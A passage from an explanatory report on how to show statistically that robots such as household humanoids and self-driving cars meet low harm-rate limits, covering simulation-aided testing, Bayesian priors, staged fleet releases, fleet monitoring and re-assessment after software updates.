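A better simulator would save many more trials. When Badithela and colleagues used a second simulator in place of physical tests, the correlation was 0.97 and the variance of the differences was a twentieth of the variance of the scores. With enough data, that would cut paired trials by about 95%. All of these savings assume that the extra simulated objects are typical of the real ones. If the library's objects were harder to grasp than the real ones, the correction would not detect the difference.

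A safety test with no harms is an extreme case of the table's last row. If the robot harms nobody in 60 paired trials, either in simulation or in reality, every difference is zero, so the correction is also zero and looks perfectly precise. Missed harms could still occur in up to about 5% of tasks. SureSim is better suited to common events, such as dropped cups, or the harm rates above 10% that some language-model planners have on current safety suites. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating fine manipulation, uses the same kind of correction, also to estimate average performance.

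Some methods of combining real and simulated trials rely too much on the simulator. Badithela and colleagues tested one such method, control variates, on artificial data with a known average. At the lower confidence levels, its intervals were narrower than SureSim's, but as the number of simulated trials grew, they contained the true average less often than they should have. A buyer should therefore check that a method's guarantee holds for small samples.

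Pairing also takes a lot of work because the tester has to recreate each physical scene in simulation. Chen and Weng's method doesn't need pairing because it uses simulators only to place bets. For every possible value of the robot's average score, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value before each physical trial. The simulators' predictions determine the bets, with more weight given to simulators that have predicted well. Only real outcomes change the gambler's wealth, and once it reaches 20, the tester can rule out that value at 95% confidence. An inaccurate simulator leads to poor bets and a wide confidence interval, but the guarantee still holds. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

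When no trial fails, however, even perfect bets can't improve on the zero-failure formula. The gambler can't bet more than their whole wealth, so the largest allowed bet against a harm rate of *p* multiplies that wealth by 1/(1 − *p*) after each clean trial. After *n* clean trials the wealth is at most 1/(1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 20 when (1 − *p*)^*n* is 0.05. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 therefore takes at least 299 clean physical trials, however good the simulators are.

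### Priors for a record without harm

Another way to shorten the test is to use a prior that reflects what people already know about the robot. Winkler and colleagues use beta priors, which work like the results of imaginary earlier trials. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* is equivalent to seeing *a* harms in *a* + *b* trials, and each harm-free trial in the real test adds 1 to *b*.

The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, as if the robot had already caused one harm in two trials. Its 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/(*n* + 1), so 300 clean trials give 1%, as with the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, has *a* = *b* = 0.5. Its bound is about 1.9/*n*, or 0.64% after the same 300 trials. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the bound as much as running over 50% more clean trials.

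An informative prior can lower the bound much further. If *a* stays at 1, the bound is about 3/(*n* + *b*), so a maker who sets *b* to 2,701 can report 0.1% after 300 clean trials. Without the informative prior, reaching that bound would take about 3,000 clean trials, so the prior stands in for 2,700 trials that were not run. This may be reasonable if a very similar robot completed about that many without failure, but the maker has to justify the comparison.

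Counting imaginary trials can also understate how strong a prior is. In the contrast-agent example, the doctor's prior was equivalent to only 28 patients, yet it cut the upper bound to a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, because an *a* of 0.042 puts most of the probability on risks very close to zero. If the new agent had been less like the old one than the doctor assumed, 167 patients without a reaction would have done little to correct the doctor's estimate.

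### An even chance of another clean period

The even odds that Littlewood and Strigini give a system of running failure-free for as long again come from a short calculation. Their observer starts by considering every failure rate *λ* equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for *λ* is *t*₀e^(−*λt*₀). The chance of *t* more clean hours at a given rate is e^(−*λt*), and averaging this over the density gives

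chance of *t* more clean hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 3 million hours without an injury, the household robot therefore has an even chance of going another 3 million without one. A fleet of 100,000 robots that each work 1,000 hours a year would work those hours in 11 days. The chance that the fleet works a full year without an injury is 3/103, or 3%. The chance of no injury stays at 95% or higher for only the next 158,000 robot-hours, which the fleet would work in about 14 hours.

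Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some opinion about a system before testing it. They therefore ask what someone would need to believe beforehand to be convinced by a short test. In their example, an observer must conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The test barely changed the opinions of two observers who reached 50%, since one had to start at 46% and the other at 49.9%.

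They conclude that confidence in very low failure rates has to come almost entirely from strong beliefs held before a test of feasible length, and that these beliefs need a scientific basis, which they doubt software developers usually have. In their analysis, combining a good development record with a long failure-free test increases confidence only modestly.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

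A full prior assigns a probability to every possible harm rate, which is more than most assessors can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to specify much less. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to self-driving cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

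The assessor states a prior confidence *θ* that the harm rate is no higher than a goal *ε*, which is stricter than the claimed limit *p*. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that the household robot causes at most one injury per 100 million hours, while the claimed limit is one per million hours. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

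When the test produces no harm, the worst prior allows just two possibilities. With probability *θ* the harm rate is exactly *ε*, because a robot that only just meets the goal is less likely to have a clean record than a safer one. Otherwise the rate is just above *p*, because a clean record is weaker evidence against that rate than against any higher one. The worst prior puts nothing between *ε* and *p*, since any probability there would support the claim. After *n* clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

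*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Solving for *n* gives the length of the test:

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / ln[(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *p*)].

For small rates, the denominator is almost exactly *p* − *ε*. With *c* at 95% and *θ* at 50%, the numerator is ln 19, or about 2.94. If *ε* is much smaller than *p*, the test requires about 2.9/*p* clean trials, nearly the same as the rule of three. Raising *θ* to 90% lowers the numerator to ln(19/9), or about 0.75, and the number of trials to about 0.75/*p*.

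The table applies the formula to the household robot and to the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used in the RAND report. In both cases, the goal is a hundred times stricter than the claim.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean hours for the household robot | Fatality-free miles for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 476 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 273 million |
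| 80% | 1.6 million | 144 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The assessor's confidence before testing explains how 69 million miles can replace RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs more miles than RAND's method requires, and one who starts at 95% needs no test.

The 95% in this method depends on the assessor's prior, unlike a confidence level. An unsafe robot may well pass the test. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a 5% chance of driving 275 million. The shorter test is therefore a weak check on the cars, and most of the confidence comes from the prior.

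The saving also depends on how strict the goal is. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the household robot causes at most one injury per 2 million hours, half the claimed limit, the test has to last 1.5 million hours. If the goal is just 25% below the limit, the test has to last the full 3 million hours. No amount of failure-free testing supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

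For less demanding claims, the test can be short. In an example from Zhao, Robu and colleagues, the claim is that robots inspecting offshore rigs fail less than once per 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90% confident that they fail less than once per 10,000. The formula then requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 2,995 by the usual calculation, and one robot could plausibly drive either distance.

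An assessor has to work out the worst prior separately for each question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for estimating the average failure rate gives overoptimistic answers about whether the rate is below a limit, and vice versa. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the observed data, the statistical model and the claim can each change which prior is conservative. It also shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The formula above assumes independent trials, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated.

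### After the first failure

Conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles once the test includes a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths that must show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal, compared with 5.0 billion for RAND's method and about 6.4 billion for standard Bayesian priors. In another example, with one death and a stricter limit, it requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1 billion for the standard priors.

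The requirement jumps after a failure because the worst prior changes. Besides the goal, the assessor states the lowest physically possible harm rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. Zhao and colleagues use one death per million billion miles. Under the new worst prior, any car that meets the goal has this lowest rate. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is very strong evidence that the tested car doesn't meet the goal.

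For the household robot, suppose the lowest possible rate is one injury per 10 billion hours. A single injury during the test then raises the requirement from 0.75 million hours to about 10 million, more than twice the 4.74 million hours required by an ordinary test that allows one injury. If the lowest possible rate is one per trillion hours, the requirement after one injury is 14.6 million hours. No one can measure rates that low, so the length of the test depends partly on a guess. A strong prior makes the test much shorter if no injury occurs, but a single injury can make it longer than an ordinary test.

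### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor then lowers this figure somewhat in case the data are unreliable.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first *m* products and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. For the household robot, a success would mean an earlier robot with less than one injury per 100 million hours. Showing that for a single robot at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without an injury, and no maker of household robots is likely to have eight such products. The new robot would also have to be similar to the old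 ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is even harder to judge for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways that are difficult to predict.

A more promising source is a safety function that doesn't depend on the learned policy. The household robot could have a separate limiter that cuts the power whenever the arm moves too fast or presses too hard. Its program only compares a few measurements with fixed limits, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the policy. A proof that the program is correct would help, but it would apply to a formal description of the limiter and wouldn't show whether the force limit is too high for a toddler.

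Even a simple program has some chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear industry guidelines, engineers may never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. If the household robot's limiter fails at that rate and is needed once per 1,000 hours, it fails when needed once per 10 million hours. To meet the goal of one injury per 100 million hours, at most one in ten of those failures can injure someone. That seems achievable for a light, slow arm, but not for a heavy one.

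The limiter prevents only injuries from speed and force, not scalds or slips on spilled oil. If an assessor is 90% confident about impacts but only 50% confident about scalds, the confidence that the whole robot meets the goal can't be above 50%. The test then needs 3 million hours, the same as without the limiter. To get the full reduction in test time, the maker needs strong evidence about every important type of injury, or has to restrict the claim to impacts.

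Records of a limiter in use can support the prior only if they are detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can end up dangerously overconfident. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Finding out requires reconstructing what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may itself be wrong.

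Zhao and colleagues also count failure-free simulation as a reason for higher prior confidence. This is reasonable to the extent that the simulator is accurate, but missed harms limit the value of simulation here too. The maker must also avoid counting evidence twice. If 300 failure-free physical tasks helped persuade the assessor to start at 90% confidence, those tasks can't also count towards the test.

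A buyer who doesn't share the maker's prior can redo the calculation. For the household robot, 750,000 failure-free hours roughly double the odds that the robot meets the goal rather than having a harm rate at the claimed limit. The maker's probability that it meets the goal rises from 90% to 95%. A buyer who starts at 50% should end at 68%, and one who starts at 10% should end at 19%.

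## Releasing robots in stages and counting harm in use

If testing and earlier evidence can't supply 3 million hours before release, the maker has to collect the rest from robots already at work. The people around the first robots then bear a risk that nobody has measured. A staged release limits that risk by starting with a few robots, counting the harm they cause, and adding more only while that count stays at zero.

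### Fleet-hours

One household robot would need 342 years to accumulate the required failure-free hours, while a thousand robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days. If each home uses its robot for 1,000 hours a year, 3,000 homes would need a year.

Agility wants the next version of Digit, its warehouse humanoid, to work more than 20 hours a day, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). At 20 hours a day, a thousand such robots would finish three million hours in 150 days. But *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), an investment site's reading of Agility's stock-market filing, reports that the company has three robots at its flagship customer. Those three would need 137 years. An order for 1,000 more is due to ship in 2027.

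### What published fleet records could support

Robot makers announce operating hours and boxes moved far more readily than injuries. The bounds below therefore assume that nobody was injured and that any injury would have become public.

| Robot | Published exposure | Best bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, warehouse humanoid | 65,000 hours | 46 injuries per million hours |
| Digit at one warehouse in Georgia | 100,000 totes moved | 1 injury in 33,000 totes |
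| Stretch, box-unloading robot | 50 million boxes | 1 injury in 17 million boxes |
| Figure's humanoid, household tasks | 30 homes | 1 home in 10 with an injury |

The Digit figures come from MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A robot that injured people at the same rate as warehouse and transport workers get hurt, 22 injuries per million hours, would have a 24% chance of working 65,000 hours without an injury. The tote count may also be out of date, since Robotics & Automation News (2025) had already reported the same count.

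Boston Dynamics' Stretch has by far the largest count. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. If one robot unloads 500 boxes an hour, which is only a guess, 50 million boxes took 100,000 hours, and the bound is 30 injuries per million hours, still 30 times the household robot's claimed rate.

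Much less data is available for household robots. Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Trials in the same home share its stairs, pets and children, so it is more cautious to count homes than trials. Even if nobody was hurt in these 30 homes, a similar visit could still injure someone in up to 9.5% of homes.

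Shipments are a poor guide to how many hours robots work. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a count by Counterpoint Research of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped so far in 2026. If all of them worked eight hours a day, they would log 3 million hours in ten days. But an industry founder quoted by Nexithon Technologies estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed last year, only a few thousand actually work. Humanoids also come from many makers, so a bound from their pooled hours would apply to the average humanoid rather than to any particular model.

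Pooling with older kinds of robot would be worse. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a fleet of five million, which would log 3 million hours in under three hours if each robot worked 2,000 hours a year. Many of those robots repeat fixed movements behind a fence, so their record provides almost no evidence about a humanoid in a kitchen. Even Digit's hours may not carry over to its successor, Digit 5, which is a new robot in new operating conditions. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility designed it to work close to people.

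### How fast a fleet can grow

After *n* hours without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the hourly harm rate, so the next *m* hours could bring up to 3*m*/*n* harms on average. If the next stage doubles the total exposure, that bound is 3 harms, whether *n* is a thousand or a million. To keep it to 0.1, the stage can add at most *n*/30 hours, or about 3% of the hours already logged.

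The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one harm in the stage according to Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion about the harm rate.

| Harms allowed in the next stage, at the upper bound | Growth per stage | Stages from 10,000 to 1 million hours | Chance of harm in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 7 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 16 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 30 | 14% |
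| 0.1 | 3.3% | 140 | 3% |

Each stage of the release lasts only until the maker has confirmed that nobody got hurt in it. With weekly reports, 140 stages take 2.7 years. If every robot's owner reports daily and the maker can halt the whole fleet overnight, they take less than five months. The fleet would start with about 42 robots working eight hours a day and end with about 4,000. Switching from weekly to daily reports speeds up the release about as much as raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.7 would.

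The figures in the first column are also pessimistic, because a robot with a harm rate of 3/*n* has only a 5% chance of completing *n* clean hours. Whatever the harm rate, the chance that a robot completes *n* clean hours and then hurts someone in the next stage is at most 1.2% if exposure grows by 3.3%, and at most 25% if exposure doubles.

The reasonable level of caution depends on the harm. For cuts that need stitches, allowing 0.5 or even 1 per stage seems defensible, at least if everyone in the home has agreed to take part. For deaths, 0.1 is hard to defend, and the early stages provide hardly any evidence about them. Ten thousand hours without a death are consistent with a death rate about 18,000 times that of US workers, so evidence that the robot won't kill anyone has to come from other sources, such as limits on its weight and force. Delay also causes harm if the robot is safer than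 the person it replaces, but for housework nobody has the human baseline needed to calculate how much.

A maker can't use the rule to start a release, because it allows no hours of use for a robot that has no harm-free hours yet. The maker has to get the first 10,000 hours from trials with dummies or informed volunteers, or rely on prior confidence in the robot's safety.

### Supervision, speed limits and restricted sites

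Precautions make each stage safer, but the clean hours then apply only to a robot with those precautions. Suppose a supervisor with a stop button prevents nine out of ten injuries. After 10,000 clean hours, the supervised robot injures someone less than once per 3,333 hours. Without the supervisor, the rate could be ten times as high, so the 10,000 hours count as only 1,000 for the unsupervised robot. The maker also has to measure what share of injuries the supervisor prevents, because too low an estimate would make the unsupervised robot look safer than it is.

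Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring the safety of self-driving cars by how often the supervising driver takes over. Drivers take over when a ride is merely uncomfortable, and they overlook dangers that pass without consequence. As the car improves, they trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers may become rarer partly because the drivers miss more. A company judged by the count also has a reason to reduce takeovers instead of accidents.

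A speed limit reduces harm even when nobody is supervising the robot. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A calculation in Strigini's (2025) workshop slides helps show the value of such limits. Engineers might be 90% sure that a system's failure probability is 1 in 10 million, with a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that they are wrong. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. If a slow, light arm keeps the probability to 1 in 10,000 whatever the policy does, the overall probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the speed limit later would remove that protection, so it should count as a new stage.

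Restricted sites are the easiest place to begin because a warehouse has trained adults and no toddlers, and the employer has to record injuries. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the fleet grew steadily to 1,000 over that period and every robot worked eight hours a day, it would pass 3 million total hours in just under three years. Those hours could support a claim about warehouses, but a household version would still need its own hours of use in homes.

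### Expanding faster with prior confidence

A maker who already has good reasons to trust a robot can release it in larger steps. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how large those steps can be. An assessor first states a probability *P* that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Like conservative Bayesian inference for a constant rate, the method then assumes the worst case for anything the assessor has not specified.

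Suppose that a faulty system would have had a chance *x* of staying clean so far. The chance that the system stays clean for *k* times as long again is then

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*],

and the method uses whichever *x* makes this smallest. The worst case is a fault common enough to be a threat in the next stage but rare enough to have stayed hidden until now.

| Next stage, relative to clean use so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
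|---|---|
| 4% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% |
| The same again | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

An assessor needs very little prior confidence to justify a short stage. For a stage 100 times as long as the record so far, the assessor needs prior confidence of about 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

Bishop and colleagues call the permitted amount of future use the confidence horizon and show how quickly a growing fleet uses it up. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. Given the assessor's prior confidence of 92%, that record permits five times as much future use, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. The allowance lasts only ten months if a factory adds ten vehicles a month, but more than 15 if it adds just three a month for the first year.

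We can't reasonably expect a household robot to be completely free of dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues assume a very low accident rate instead of perfection, which works as long as the fleet is too small to expect an accident at that rate. In their example, an assessor who starts out 80% confident in such a rate can expand a test fleet from one car to three and then to nine in successive months, with a 90% chance of no mishap at each step. That growth is far faster than 3% per stage because of the assessor's prior opinion. They consider their model sound for many vehicles in protected places such as mines, but only in much more restricted cases for cars sold to the public.

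### Monitoring a fleet that never stops

Halting the fleet at the first injury makes sense while the fleet is small. A large fleet will injure people regularly even if its harm rate is only at the claimed limit. The maker then needs an alarm that goes off when the rate exceeds that limit and stays reliable however often someone checks the figures.

A running ratio like the one in a sequential test can do this. For the household robot, it could compare a clearly unacceptable rate of five injuries per million hours with the limit of one. The ratio starts at 1. Every injury multiplies it by 5, and every 100,000 injury-free hours multiply it by 0.67. If it reaches 20, the maker halts the fleet. If the robot's injury rate is at or below the limit, the chance of ever halting the fleet this way is at most 5%, even if the maker checks every hour for decades.

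The alarm goes off if there are two injuries in the first 56,000 hours or three in the first 458,000. A fleet with the unacceptable rate would injure about four people, on average, before it stopped. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would reach that point in about three and a half months.

A long clean record makes this alarm slow to respond. After 3 million injury-free hours, the ratio is about 0.000006, and it would take ten injuries in quick succession to reach 20. If a worn part or a bad update then made the robots dangerous, the alarm would come far too late. Engineers often solve this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. The 5% limit then no longer applies to the fleet's whole life, because even a good robot will eventually set off the alarm. The maker should state the average time until such a false alarm.

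Both versions depend on the records. Salako and Muhammad describe a log for self-driving cars that records every decision by a safety monitor, along with the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data needed to judge the decision later. The version number is essential for a fleet that receives updates, because it shows which operating hours belong to which version of the robot.

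### Restarting the count after an update

Strictly speaking, a robot with a changed policy is a new robot, and its count starts at zero. A thousand robots working eight hours a day log about 240,000 hours a month. If the maker updates them monthly and restarts the count, it can't show a rate below 12.5 injuries per million hours for any version. To support the household claim, the maker would have to freeze the software for more than a year.

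The case for restarting is that a fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to be confident that the fix introduced no new fault except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Their warning about small changes also applies to robots. Strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to a part that can't bear it, and retraining a robot to keep a pan away from adults' hands might make it move the pan towards a toddler's hands.

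Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, argue that repeating the whole test after every change is impractical, and that a new test is usually much shorter than the record it replaces. A strict restart also penalizes makers for improving safety, because a maker with 3 million harm-free hours would lose its safety claim on the day it installed a better brake.

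Sending an update to a few robots first limits the harm a bad one can do, but it doesn't replace the lost hours of evidence. If 50 of the 1,000 robots run the new version for a month, they log 12,000 hours. With no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is 250 per million hours. A trial of this size would reveal a disastrous update but not one that doubled a low injury rate.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

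Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which the assessor states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has 90% prior confidence. The table shows how much further the new version has to drive to support the same claim, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. It also applies the formula to the household robot after 750,000 clean hours.

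| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further clean miles for the car | Further clean hours for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 0.21 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million |

With a doubt of just 1%, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original test miles. At 80%, it needs more miles than the old version did, despite the old version's record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor's 90% confidence applied directly to the old version but applies to the new one only through a weaker belief.

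Surprisingly, too good a record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show a case in which confidence in the new version peaks after about 500 million clean trials of the old one and then falls. The assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse, so the worst prior puts all the doubt on the possibility that the old version was extremely safe and the new one's harm rate is just over the limit. Each further clean trial makes it more likely that the old version was extremely safe, which also makes this possibility more likely.

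The problem disappears if the assessor can justify a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse *however safe the old one was*. This belief suits an update that only adds a separate safety monitor, since the new version should then fail only where the old one would also fail. As the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version approaches the assessor's confidence that the update made it no worse. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, a long enough record could support the household claim at once. At 80%, the new version would still need about 1.6 million clean hours of its own, however long the old record is.

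Few robot updates are that simple. Even an added monitor can do harm if it stops a humanoid in mid-step or freezes an arm holding a hot pan over someone's lap. Retraining can change what a robot does in any situation, so the stronger belief is hard to justify for a new policy. Past updates could supply the evidence, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated successes, reaching 99% takes 98 past updates, all harmless, and someone would need to have established that each one was. For a retrained policy, restarting the count seems the safer default. Repeating the simulated and staged hazard trials on every new version is still worthwhile, because they catch large mistakes with little effort.

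### Extrapolating an improving trend

The most optimistic approach is to treat updates as evidence of progress. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers fix each fault, and use it to predict the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini think these models are accurate in many cases for modest reliability targets, but their data from testing a command and control system show the difficulty with ambitious ones.

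| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Test time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The estimated mean grew roughly with the square root of test time, so each further doubling of the mean would take nearly four times the total testing. If the trend continued, a mean of one million would take a test time of about 33 billion. A failure-free test of the finished system would support the same mean after a test time of 3 million.

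Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. One such fault in a robot would add little risk, but 44 of them would reach the limit of one injury per million hours if every error caused an injury.

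Fitting the curve also takes failures, 130 of them in this example, and no maker should collect 130 injuries to estimate a trend. A maker could instead count a more common event, such as a supervisor stepping in, but that brings all the problems of counting interventions. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model fitted to past improvements won't show that the latest change made things worse until the next failure arrives surprisingly early. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

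Zhao and colleagues still recommend these growth models for planning future road tests. They also suggest that a model could supply the prior confidence for a conservative Bayesian calculation if the predictions it made with 99% confidence had generally been right. Researchers have rarely checked them at such high confidence levels.
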